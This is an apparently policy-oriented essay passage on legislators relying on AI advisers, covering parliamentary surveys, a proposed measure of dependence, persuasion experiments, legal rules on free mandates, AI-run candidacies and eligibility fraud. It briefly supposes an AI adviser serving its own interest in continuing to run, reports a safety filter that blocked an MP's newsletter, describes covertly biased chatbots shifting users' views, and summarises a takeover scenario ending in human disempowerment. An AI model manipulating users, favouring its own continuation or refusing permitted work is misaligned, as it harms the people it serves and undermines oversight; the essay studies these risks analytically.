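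The best survey comes from France's lower house, the Assemblée nationale (2026), which sent a questionnaire to its 2,600 deputies and staff in March 2026 and received 425 usable replies. About 85 per cent of respondents used AI, and roughly half used it daily. Of the 363 who described their uses, 61 per cent used it to reword emails and letters, 53 per cent to summarise documents and 43 per cent for internet research. Only 8 per cent used it for strategy, and the list of uses did not include deciding how to vote.

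These figures probably overstate use, because people who like AI had more reason to reply. The figures also do not separate deputies from their staff. In interviews, one user said everyone in the deputies' teams uses AI, whether or not they admit it. The officials who ran the interviews found that teams accept AI drafts for batches of standard emails but always reread and rewrite speeches and personal letters. The Assemblée nationale's *Conseils pour l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026) tells deputies to check AI output and reminds them that they remain responsible for how they use AI.

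Parliamentary texts provide evidence of AI use that does not depend on politicians admitting it. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on texts written before 2021 and on AI-written versions of them. In later texts, it flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5 per cent of British written statements from the first four months of 2026 and in 9.4 per cent of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. None of the texts disclosed AI use. Some of the flags are false alarms, since the detector also flagged 2.4 per cent of British texts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The British statements are a poor guide to ordinary MPs, because ministers issue them and civil servants often draft them, whereas the Swedish motions come from members of parliament themselves.

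Parliaments are also adopting AI as institutions. In preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2026 survey, 88 per cent of parliaments report using it (IPU, *Implementing AI in parliaments*). Of the 36 chambers detailed in the *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, the conference of the EU parliaments' European affairs committees, eighteen use AI to draft or summarise documents and sixteen use it for research, but only five use it to analyse legislative proposals. The UK Parliament wants 1,000 active users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by April 2027, according to *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, a paper by a senior House of Commons official (Davies, 2026).

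None of this evidence shows that a legislator voted a certain way because a chatbot recommended it. But surveys like these would be unlikely to reveal such a case, because their questions are about tasks and few members would volunteer that they had let software decide.

### Staff, parties and copied bills

Legislators have always relied on others for some of their decisions. Members of the US Congress now side with their own party more than nine times in ten on votes that divide the parties. British party managers, known as whips, send MPs a weekly notice that underlines the votes they must attend, with three lines under the most important. An MP who has spent the afternoon in meetings may vote as her whip indicates without reading the amendment.

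Some legislators also let outsiders write their bills. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that, over eight years, American state legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from templates written by interest groups. More than 2,100 of those bills became law. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislators with less time and fewer staff relied more on templates from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings conservative legislators together with businesses.

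A large staff does not guarantee good advice either. In a survey that Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes published in 2019, senior congressional aides were often badly wrong about what voters in their own districts or states wanted.

The realistic comparison for a member who relies on AI is a tired member who follows her whip or introduces a lobbyist's template bill, not an ideal legislator who reads everything and thinks for herself. But AI differs from those influences in two ways. Voters can see a candidate's party on the ballot and often choose her because of it, whereas they may not know which chatbot she uses. And rival parties have separate whips, but they could all use the same AI system.

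### A measure of dependence

To find out how much a member depends on her adviser, an examiner would have to change the advice and see whether her vote changed too. Nobody appears to have done this with legislators and AI, but the test is easy to describe. The examiner takes a large set of comparable bills and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the adviser recommends yes or no. The member's dependence is then

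D = P(votes yes | advised yes) − P(votes yes | advised no).

D is the share of bills a legislator supports when the advice is yes, minus the share she supports when the advice is no. If she always follows the advice, D is 1. If the advice makes no difference on average, D is 0, and if she tends to vote against it, D is negative. A coin toss decides the advice because otherwise the adviser might recommend yes mainly on bills that she would have supported anyway.

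Suppose a member, Tom, votes yes on 55 per cent of bills when the advice is yes and on 45 per cent when it is no. His D is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. His colleague Nadia votes yes on 95 per cent when the advice is yes and on 5 per cent when it is no, so her D is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

Outside the test, where nobody randomises the advice, Tom and Nadia could still agree with their usual advisers equally often, on 90 bills out of 100. Tom defers to his adviser on 10 bills and decides the other 90 himself. The adviser can predict his views well from his speeches and past votes, so on 80 of those 90 it recommends what he would have chosen anyway. Nadia defers to her adviser on 90 bills. She has firm views about the other 10 and votes against the advice on all of them.

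| Out of 100 bills | Tom (D = 0.10) | Nadia (D = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice, whatever it is | 10 | 90 |
| Decides alone and agrees with the adviser | 80 | 0 |
| Decides alone and disagrees | 10 | 10 |
| Total agreement | 90 | 90 |

Nadia's adviser decides for her, while Tom's predicts him well, but a journalist who compared their votes with the adviser's recommendations would conclude that they were equally dependent. Only the coin-toss test can distinguish them. In that test, Tom still follows the advice on ten bills in a hundred. If he splits the other ninety evenly, he votes yes on 55 bills in a hundred when the advice is yes and on 45 in a hundred when it is no.

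Researchers have experimented on real legislators' votes before. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal, and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's 70 representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Butler and Nickerson varied only who received the information, and all of it was real, so their experiment was much easier to defend than a test of D would be.

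A test of D would also need many bills. With fifty bills advised each way, the estimate for Nadia would have a margin of error of about 0.09, which is small enough to show that she is highly dependent. Tom's margin would be about 0.20, too large to show whether he was dependent at all. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,500 bills, more than many legislators vote on in a term.

### What the test would miss

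The most obvious problem is that the adviser would have to give false advice, recommending votes it would not otherwise have recommended. On a real bill, this could change the law. Practice bills would avoid that, but members might be more careless when nothing was at stake, or more careful because they knew someone was watching. Members could agree in advance to receive some false advice, as long as the examiner corrected it before the real vote, but they would then be more suspicious than usual and look less dependent than they were.

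It would be more honest to use two advisers that really disagree and toss a coin to decide which one the member hears from. But this works only for contested bills, and a member may rely on her adviser most for the dull ones.

A high D also doesn't prove deference. If the adviser warns that a bridge design is unsafe and produces the engineers' calculations, a sensible member will change her vote because of that evidence, not merely because the adviser recommended it. To isolate deference, the examiner could give her the same briefing every time, with the best arguments on each side, and change only the recommendation at the end.

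D also doesn't measure how often a member seeks advice. This matters because a member who obeys her adviser but consults it twice a year is less of a worry than one who partly follows it every day. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an online experiment that studies seeking advice separately from relying on it. Participants play city managers who make a forecast, may receive advice from an AI system or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. In one part of the game the advice appears automatically, so changes in the forecast show how much people rely on advice they have already seen. In another, they have to enter a code within a time limit to get the advice, which shows whether they seek it.

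D's biggest gap is control of the agenda. Suppose Helen's adviser leaves an amendment off her shortlist because it would let hospitals buy software from the developer's competitors. She then studies the five amendments listed and votes as she thinks best. Her D could be zero, yet the adviser has still helped to defeat the missing amendment. An examiner could measure this effect by adding amendments to her shortlist and removing them at random, then comparing how often she supports them when they are listed and when they are not. Party leaders and committee chairs already decide much of what members get to vote on, but their colleagues can see what they leave out and complain about it.

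### Experiments on advice

Most experiments on political advice from AI have tested members of the public. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to legislative work. It had 299 American participants, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. Each participant acted as a mayor, divided money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, discussed the plan with a chatbot, and then submitted a final budget. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

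Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. The chatbots swayed people who noticed the bias about as much as those who didn't, but had slightly less effect on people who said they knew more about AI.

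The same participants also discussed obscure political topics with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to conservative proposals such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Their odds of a larger shift in that direction were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral version. These effects are substantial for a short conversation, but most participants knew little about the topics beforehand, and none had to answer to voters afterwards. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model by now. A newer system might be more persuasive, though legislators might resist it more because they have a party and a record to defend.

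AI can influence people who have not asked for its opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant's opinion affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. Again, the participants were not politicians. But if the result holds for legislators, Helen might get her position from a speech she had only asked a chatbot to draft.

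A chatbot that flatters its users can still make their decisions more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested this with 1,500 participants and 30 standard choice problems, mostly from economics. The AI worded its advice to suit each person's first inclination, but the advice still drew people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A chamber whose members all used one system might therefore become more uniform, even if each member felt that the system agreed with her. The choice problems did not include votes on bills, so the study gives a reason to look for the effect in a legislature but does not show that it occurs there.

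Studies of real officials are more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Participants in the second experiment, who were not civil servants, were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them wary. In another Dutch experiment (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), police officers followed an AI system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment, and adding explanations did not increase their trust.

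The Dutch officials, however, were responding to predictions about particular cases, not to a chatbot that could argue back. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might lead users to form distorted beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. Anthropic, which has an interest in how its product looks, took part in the research. The rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, so they are weak evidence of how often a member would let Claude settle a vote.

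### Whom the adviser serves

Nadia's D of 0.90 would be less alarming if her adviser faithfully served her voters. Deferring to an adviser and serving digital interests are separate problems. A member who thinks for herself might conclude that digital minds deserve more money and vote for it every time. Her D would be zero, and excluding her would punish her for her opinion. Another member might obey an adviser that always puts humans first.

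Helen's AI adviser might be loyal to her, her voters, its developer or itself. Suppose that during an electricity shortage the legislature considers a bill to supply data centres before homes. An adviser loyal to Helen would recommend the vote that best fits her principles. One loyal to her voters would probably recommend voting no, even if Helen liked the bill. One loyal to its developer would recommend voting yes if the developer owned data centres, and one loyal to itself might do the same if it had an interest in continuing to run, which current systems may not have.

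One vote would not show whether the adviser was serving its developer or itself, because both would gain from it. An examiner would need bills on which their interests conflict, such as one that let digital minds refuse work, which would benefit digital minds at developers' expense. If an adviser that claimed to speak for Helen's voters supported that bill when they overwhelmingly opposed it, she would have reason to worry. She could not be sure that it was serving itself, because it might have misjudged her voters, as congressional aides do.

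A supplier's priorities have already interfered with a member's work in a minor way. Davies reports that Copilot blocks or deflects requests when its safety filters detect possible political advocacy. Microsoft aims to reduce misinformation and unintended persuasion, but in one case the filter stopped an MP from writing a newsletter. The MP at least knew that the tool had refused, whereas it would be harder to notice if a tool drafted the newsletter but softened every criticism of technology companies.

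An adviser may also lean one way unintentionally. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on topics that liberals usually support. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that language models have implicit political preferences, which can change how people distribute money. A member who asked for a neutral summary of a welfare bill might get a slightly slanted one without her or the developer realising it.

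Slight dependence matters more when many members share an adviser. On average, changing the adviser's recommendation from no to yes adds as many yes votes as the sum of the members' D scores. If 200 members each had a D of 0.10, like Tom, the change would add about 20 votes, which could decide a close division. Twenty members like Nadia, with a D of 0.90, would add only 18. A legislature that looked only for heavily dependent individuals might therefore miss a larger influence spread across many members.

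Legislative AI use is already somewhat concentrated. In the French survey, 63 per cent of the respondents who used AI used ChatGPT, more than three times the share who used the next most popular system, Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. Only 12 of the 250 respondents who listed concerns mentioned national control of the technology, although some deputies and staff asked the Assemblée nationale for a French or European system. A chamber could weaken any one developer's influence by making members use advisers from several developers, but this would not help much if all the systems had learned the same leanings from similar training data.

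### The case for relying on an adviser

Members with the fewest resources have the most to gain from AI. If legislators copy lobbyists' templates because they lack time or staff, an assistant that reads a long bill overnight and explains what each clause changes might make them more independent. It could also tell a backbencher what her whip would rather not mention, such as how a tax change would affect her district. The New Mexico experiment suggests that this kind of information can bring legislators' votes closer to what their constituents want.

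Supporters can go further and argue that it is reasonable to defer outright to a better-informed adviser, just as people follow their doctors' advice without reading medical journals. But a patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere, and one doctor's mistake affects only that doctor's patients. If one AI system advises a whole chamber, every member may make the same mistake at once, and a member who has stopped reading bills would find it hard to notice. In the French survey, 14 per cent of the respondents who listed concerns mentioned dependence or the loss of critical thinking.

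A bolder idea connects the adviser directly to the voters. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes an AI that learns a citizen's political preferences from conversations and past votes. It could help her decide hundreds of ballot questions and would ask her when unsure. Much more speculatively, millions of these proxies might debate and vote on legislation. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes a similar system in which each citizen has one AI delegate and decides how much freedom to give it.

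Neither proposal is about advisers to legislators, but the idea also applies to them. Before each vote, Helen's adviser could ask the proxies of everyone in her district and recommend what most of them wanted. Her D might be 0.95, but she would be following her constituents' wishes unusually closely. The law may or may not let a legislator bind herself like that, but it is hard to call it a betrayal of human voters. If proxies were limited to humans, the arrangement might even suit a chamber meant to preserve the power of existing citizens.

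AI Frontiers acknowledges that the scheme would fail if the proxies misunderstood their owners, favoured the company that built them or were hacked. The same article raises a deeper objection, that people do not already have a complete set of political opinions for a machine to find. They form opinions by learning, talking and arguing. A voter who lets her proxy do the arguing might start to accept its account of what she thinks, and the proxies would then be supplying human opinion more than reporting it.

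Lavi worries most that someone would have to organise the system centrally and then give up control of it, which people who seek power rarely do. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that nobody can ever use the system unless someone develops it, and that developing it creates at least a slight chance of a much better democracy. The wager leaves out the possibility that someone develops the system and keeps control of it, which could be worse than the politics she hopes to replace.

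Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) cites an official British survey from June 2026 in which only 4 per cent of respondents would trust AI to make decisions in government. Many respondents might still accept a member who used AI for research. *AI in parliament*, a study of public opinion, distinguishes between AI that helps politicians decide and AI that decides in their place. Voters can act on that distinction only if they know how their own member uses AI, and most members don't currently tell them.

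Even with perfect proxies, obedience would conflict with the chamber's purpose of bringing a human point of view into lawmaking. Helen would contribute little of her own if she always voted as her adviser recommended. She could still refuse a terrible recommendation, which is a good reason to want a person in the seat. But she would have to recognise that it was terrible, and that would be difficult if she had not read a bill for years.

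## Legal duties on legislators to decide for themselves

Many constitutions protect a legislator's right to decide for herself, but hardly any law requires her to do so. If Helen, the member working on the hospital bill, asked a chatbot how to vote on everything and always followed its answer, she would probably break no law in Germany, France or Britain. The rules on legislators' independence are meant to stop voters, parties and paymasters from giving them orders. They make such orders legally non-binding, but a member can still choose to follow them.

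### Freedom from instructions

The free mandate is the constitutional rule that nobody can legally bind legislators to vote in a particular way. Many deputies came to France's Estates-General in 1789 with written instructions from their electors, but the new National Assembly soon decided that these instructions could not bind them.

Under Article 38 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, members of the lower house represent the whole people and are "not bound by orders or instructions and responsible only to their conscience" (English text in *The Bundestag*). A German party can press a member to vote with it and expel her from its parliamentary group if she refuses, but it cannot take away her seat. Article 27 of the French Constitution makes any binding mandate void. The European Parliament's rules of procedure (2025) likewise provide that members act freely and independently, without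 binding instructions.

Some people who vote in public office must follow instructions. Members of Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, vote as their state governments direct. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020) that states may punish presidential electors who break a pledge to support their party's candidate. The drafters of a human chamber could therefore choose between free and instructed members, depending on the chamber's purpose. Members need a free mandate if the chamber exists to bring a human point of view into lawmaking, but instructed delegates might do just as well if it exists to preserve the power of existing citizens, provided that only those citizens instruct them.

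Suppose Helen is a legislator with a free mandate, and her party, a software company and ten thousand constituents all order her to follow a particular AI system. She may obey or ignore them. The system's own recommendations are not legally orders, because she has no duty to follow them.

Article 38 makes a member responsible to her conscience, which can reasonably be read as a duty to consult it, but to enforce that duty a court would have to find out why she voted as she did. People can also defer to an adviser conscientiously. Helen could reply that she had thought hard about the matter and concluded that the chatbot was better informed than she was.

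### Voting in person

Article 27 of the French Constitution also makes a member's vote personal. Parliament may allow members to delegate their votes in exceptional cases, but nobody may hold more than one colleague's vote. France has not always enforced these rules strictly. In January 1987 its Constitutional Council upheld a law even though colleagues had turned absent deputies' voting keys for them, giving the law more votes than there were deputies in the room. The Council would have objected only if someone had shown both that this misrepresented an absent deputy's position and that the law would have failed without the extra votes.

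The European Parliament (2023) requires members to vote "individually and in person" and treats any infringement as a serious breach of its standards of conduct. According to The Brussels Times' *MEP mothers win proxy voting rights in landmark rule change* (2026), members have since voted by 616 to 24, with eight abstentions, for one exception, which would allow proxy voting for up to three months before a member's due date and six months after she gives birth. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still formally adopt the change, and every member state must ratify it.

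A personal-voting rule would stop Helen from connecting her chatbot to the voting system and letting it vote while she is on holiday. Having to press the button herself might also help a little, because it gives her one last chance to refuse. Even the European exception would not let software vote, since a member can delegate only to another member. But the rule does not cover what happens before she presses the button, so she could still spend the whole debate waiting for the chatbot's yes or no and then vote that way.

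### Pledges and contracts in Britain

British law on pledges starts with the case of Walter Osborne, a railwayman who objected to a compulsory trade union levy because the union used it to support Labour MPs. The union's rules required the candidates it supported to pledge to accept the Labour Party's whip. Osborne won in the House of Lords, in a case reported in 1910. Most of the judges decided it on the narrow ground that unions had no legal power to spend money in this way. Lord Shaw objected to the pledge itself, because he thought an MP should be free to use his own judgment. Parliament let unions fund politics again in 1913.

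*Osborne* is weaker authority against pledges than it might seem, because the ruling stopped a union from collecting money and did not remove any MP from his seat.

In 1947 the House of Commons went further and resolved that members must not make contracts with outside bodies that limit their "complete independence and freedom of action in Parliament". The case concerned W. J. Brown, an independent MP who was also a paid official of a civil service union. The union wanted to end the arrangement because of his politics. The Commons found that the union's conduct did not breach parliamentary privilege.

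A member breaks this resolution by agreeing to be bound, whereas Article 38 only frees her from the obligation. If a company gave Helen its best AI system on condition that she followed the system's advice on technology bills, she would break the resolution by accepting. If the company attached no conditions, she could follow the advice without breaking the resolution, though she might have to declare the gift.

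British law also offers no obvious way to remove her. It disqualifies MPs for holding certain public offices or serving a long prison sentence, among other reasons, but not for letting someone else make their decisions. Voters can petition to recall an MP only after a prison sentence, a long enough suspension from the Commons or a conviction for false expenses claims. Helen's constituents would usually have to wait for the next election.

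### Candidates who promised to obey

In July 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", with a talking chatbot that answered voters' questions and asked them for policy ideas. If elected, he would have attended Parliament and cast the votes himself, according to Euronews' *Meet AI Steve* (2024).

How much the chatbot would have decided is unclear. Endacott told NBC New York (2024), "I'm controlled by my co-pilot", but in the same interview he promised that his decision would be his voters'. The Independent's *Meet AI Steve* describes him as a vessel for policies the bot had chosen. According to the answers in Booker-Lewis's *Election Q&A with Steve AI* (2024), local "creators" would write the policies and a separate team of "validators" would vote on them. Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI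 avatar* (2024) reports instead that the AI would formulate policies and submit them to 500 validators.

The validators would have scored policies from 1 to 10 once a week, and any policy that got more than 50 per cent would have become official. Endacott told NBC that he wanted thousands of validators, particularly locals with long commutes. With only 500, a group he had largely chosen would have directed the vote of the MP for a constituency with 74,786 electors. If the chatbot wrote the policies, the validators could have rejected its bad ideas but would not have seen the ideas it left out.

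When asked about the campaign, the Electoral Commission said that the MP would be the elected candidate, not any AI application he chose to use. The question did not arise in practice because Endacott came last of eight candidates, with 179 votes, or 0.3 per cent, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. The result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, since an independent had little chance in a seat that the Greens won with 55 per cent of the vote.

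Victor Miller made a stronger promise that summer when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He said that a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a real person could hold the office, but local officials let Miller run because he was one. He won 327 votes in the August primary, about 3 per cent. During the campaign, OpenAI shut down his chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If Miller had been in office and kept his promise, the company could have interrupted the city's government by closing his account.

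Officials in Britain and Wyoming settled who would hold the office but not who would make its decisions. Some parties have relied on the same freedom to let an online poll decide how their elected members vote. The Swedish party Demoex won a seat on Vallentuna's local council in 2002 and kept it in 2006, promising that its councillor would follow its internet votes. In Australia, Flux ran candidates on a similar promise but never won a seat in the national parliament. The Demoex councillor could legally have ignored a poll at any time, so the party's voters had to trust her to follow it.

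A human chamber could safely copy the Demoex model only if the polls were also limited to humans. Otherwise, copies of a digital mind could direct a member they had no right to elect.

Later cases have also kept a human legally in charge. In September 2025 a small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI would lead it. The human who won the leadership contest said the AI would handle matters such as distributing resources but would not dictate members' political activities. In the same month Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

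In October 2025 Rama said that Diella would have 83 "children", one to assist each Socialist member of parliament. The assistants would tell members what they had missed while out of the chamber and suggest whom to attack in reply. If the plan goes ahead, the prime minister will be supplying advice to members who are supposed to hold his government to account.

The American state bans on AI personhood would not stop candidates like Miller, who claimed no legal standing for VIC. A law limiting office to human beings would not have stopped him either.

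*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems become much better than humans at discussing policy with constituents, winning debates and avoiding scandals. The law at first bars AI systems from office, so they advise human politicians, who "all but promise publicly to serve as a rubber stamp". The economy improves, and people in many regions benefit. Some countries later give AI systems individual rights and let them stand for election. Humans become a minority of voters with almost no economic power, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve.

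Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast, and several of its steps are doubtful. For example, voters who benefit from AI advice might not go on to give AI systems the vote. But the rubber-stamp stage requires no change in the law, because a politician with a free mandate can keep such a promise for her whole career. It also requires no deception, since the voters in the scenario know what they are getting and, for a while, have good reason to like it.

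### Five rules on reliance

Current parliamentary guidance does not require legislators to decide for themselves. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 guidelines recommend human oversight of AI in parliaments, and the French National Assembly holds deputies responsible for how they use it. This is sensible advice, but Helen could accept responsibility for every vote she cast and still have let a chatbot decide each one. A legislature that wanted to restrict this would need a new rule, and there are at least five possible rules.

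**A ban on binding pledges** would make it an offence for a member to promise a supplier, a party or anyone else that she would vote as an AI system recommended. Written contracts would be fairly easy to deal with, since courts could refuse to enforce them and the chamber could punish members who signed them. Informal promises would be much harder, because a candidate could say that she "expects" to follow her AI and everyone would understand this as a promise.

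A wider ban would cover those hints too, but a hostile majority could use it against its opponents. By 2012 nearly all Republicans in the US Congress had signed a pledge to oppose tax increases, and a hostile majority could easily claim that signing it broke a ban on surrendering one's judgment. American courts would probably resist that claim. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982) the Supreme Court stopped Kentucky from voiding an election because the winner had promised to take a lower salary. The best case for the narrow ban is that it protects the member, because no one can sue Helen for ignoring her adviser if she comes to distrust it.

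**Disclosure of advisers** would require members to publish which AI systems they use, for which tasks, and who pays. Parliaments already keep similar registers of members' financial interests. Enforcement would depend heavily on members' honesty, because they can consult a chatbot in private. Software that detects AI-written text would not help much, since it cannot detect advice that a member has put into her own words.

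Disclosure would also give opponents material to use against her. In 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked it to explain the word "quantum" and to suggest podcasts to appear on. The requests were harmless, but a member who expected her rivals to read hers might stop asking about things she didn't understand. A rule could avoid most of this by requiring her to disclose only the system and the task, not the conversations. Voters would still know roughly what they were choosing, as they did in Brighton. Of the five rules, disclosure seems the easiest to justify now.

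**Publicly supplied advisers** would be AI systems that parliament bought or built, tested and gave to every member, so that members didn't have to depend on whatever a company chose to sell them. Some parliaments already control which tools people use at work. The US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 for fear of data leaks, then announced in September 2025 that it would introduce Copilot. But it would be hard to stop members from using other systems in private, especially if the official one was worse.

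The greater danger is that the majority would control the adviser. It could choose the supplier, write the system's instructions and decide what counted as neutral. Rama's plan shows how attractive that could be to a government. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the US Congress stopped funding Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, although defenders can point to the Congressional Research Service, which has served both parties for generations. It would be safer to give each party money to choose its own system and let outside experts test them all. That would also avoid having one program advise the whole chamber.

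**Voting after deliberation without devices** would make members rely on what they understood. They would prepare with any help they liked, then hand in their phones, debate behind closed doors and vote before leaving. Cardinals elect a pope under stricter conditions, and US senators had to leave their phones outside during the 2020 impeachment trial. A chamber could enforce the ban on devices fairly well at the door, but Helen could still memorise a one-word recommendation beforehand, and the chamber would have to exempt a member who speaks through an implant.

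A majority could abuse the procedure by introducing a long amendment after the doors close, when nobody can look anything up. A rule against new text after that point would prevent this. A parliament that votes on hundreds of amendments in a week could still use the procedure only for a few important bills, and the leadership might choose those bills to its own advantage.

The strongest argument for it is that it does not require anyone to investigate a member's motives. Helen would have to answer her colleagues' questions about the hospital bill in her own words, and they would notice if she did not understand it. She might also hear an argument that her chatbot had never mentioned and change her mind. She could still defer to the chatbot, but she would have to do so in front of colleagues who were trying to talk her out of it.

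**Disqualification above a level of dependence** is the only one of the five rules that directly targets a member who always obeys an adviser. The law might set a limit of 0.5 on D, which measures how much a change in an adviser's recommendation changes a member's vote. Nadia, with a score of 0.90, would lose her seat, while Tom, with 0.10, would keep his. But a member who knew about the test could cheat by tossing a coin on every practice bill to score near zero, then go back to obeying her adviser afterwards.

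The rule would also be the easiest to misuse. Whoever chose the practice bills could pick subjects on which the opposition knew little and was likely to take advice. A government two seats short of the majority needed to amend the constitution would have a strong reason to look for dependent opponents. If the test covered human advisers, it could unseat anyone who reliably followed her party's whip. In the United States, Congress could not simply pass such a rule for its own members, because the Supreme Court held in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) that the House cannot refuse to seat an elected member who meets the Constitution's qualifications. In Germany, the rule would be hard to reconcile with Article 38, since the state would be punishing a member for how she made up her mind.

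Supporters can reply that the other four rules would leave a determined Nadia in place, and that a chamber full of members like her would be human in name only. They have a point, but it is about the chamber as a whole, so nobody needs to lose a seat over it. An independent body could test members anonymously and publish only the average, which would give members less reason to cheat. If the average were 0.6, voters could ask every candidate about it at the next election, and no majority could use the figure to remove an opponent.

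## How eligibility tests can be cheated, and the cost of stricter tests

Anyone shut out of a reserved seat has a reason to look for a way in. India, Hungary, Belgium and the Philippines have all had disputes over people who took, or allegedly took, places meant for another group. None of these disputes involved a digital mind, so any lessons for human-only seats are inferences. But officials checking eligibility for those seats would start with much the same tools, such as birth records, signed declarations and electoral registers.

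### False certificates in India

India reserves some parliamentary seats, college places and government jobs for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, communities that the state lists because of their history of exclusion. Claimants prove their membership with a certificate from a local official. The Supreme Court of India (2019) called the misuse of these certificates an "endemic problem".

The main safeguards come from the Supreme Court of India's *Kumari Madhuri Patil vs Addl. Commissioner* (1994). Two sisters had won places to study medicine and dentistry as members of a Scheduled Tribe, the Mahadeo Koli. Their father's school had recorded him in 1943 as a Hindu Koli, a different community, and the court upheld the cancellation of their certificates. The medical student had only her final examination left by then, and the judges let her take it.

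The court told every state to set up a scrutiny committee of three officials, backed by a "vigilance cell" of police officers. An officer would visit the claimant's home and place of origin, read school and birth records, and interview relatives. If the person claimed to belong to a tribe, the officer would also ask about customs such as marriage and burial. The committee would have two months to finish its inquiry. A conviction for a false claim could bar someone from elected office.

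These committees check much more than a document, but disputes can still last for decades. In *Shaban Makbul Tamboli v. The State of Maharashtra & Anr* (2025), a Supreme Court of India case, an official issued the certificate in 1999, a committee invalidated it in 2018, and the parties were still in court in March 2025.

A long dispute matters more when the claimant sits in parliament. The Supreme Court of India's *Navneet Kaur Harbhajansing Kundles v. State of Maharashtra* (2024) concerned Navneet Rana, who in 2019 won a seat reserved for Scheduled Castes. Complaints about her caste certificate dated from 2013. A scrutiny committee accepted her claim in 2017, relying mainly on a college record of her grandfather's caste and a tenancy agreement from 1932. Her opponents, including a candidate she had beaten, alleged forgery and pointed out that the committee had cancelled her father's certificate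 on the day it accepted hers.

The Bombay High Court sided with them in June 2021 and cancelled her certificate. It doubted the handwriting in the college register and the testimony of a witness, aged about 82, who had identified her own grandfather's signature on the tenancy agreement. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling within weeks, as Firstpost's *SC stays Bombay HC verdict canceling caste certificate* (2021) reports, and overturned it in April 2024. The judges held that forgery was a disputed question of fact for the committee, and that the High Court should not have reweighed the evidence when there was no sign of bias or perversity. According to The Hitavada's *Relief for Navneet Rana... SC restores her scheduled caste certificate* (2024), the decision came on the last day for nominations at the next election. By then, Rana had held the seat for almost a full term with her eligibility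 in dispute.

If a human seat depended on birth records, some candidates would forge them. An Indian-style inquiry would be a reasonable defence, because it investigates a person's life as well as their documents. A recently invented person would have no former classmates or midwife to vouch for them, though a rich enough cheat might bribe people to lie. Delay would be a harder problem, because in a chamber with a veto, a member whose case is pending could cast the deciding vote on a bill. It would be safer to finish the inquiry before nominations close. The Indian court suggested that students and job applicants apply for verification six months ahead.

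### Self-declaration in Jászladány

Hungary lets its recognised minorities elect their own local councils, called minority self-governments. A municipality needs their approval for certain decisions about schools and culture. *Legal but Illegitimate* (Danka and Pallai, 2004) describes how Roma in the village of Jászladány lost control of their council. The village had 6,194 inhabitants, of whom 655 had declared themselves Roma in the 2001 census. Hungary's constitution protected the free choice of ethnic identity, so any local voter could take part in the minority election, and any voter with five supporters could stand as a candidate.

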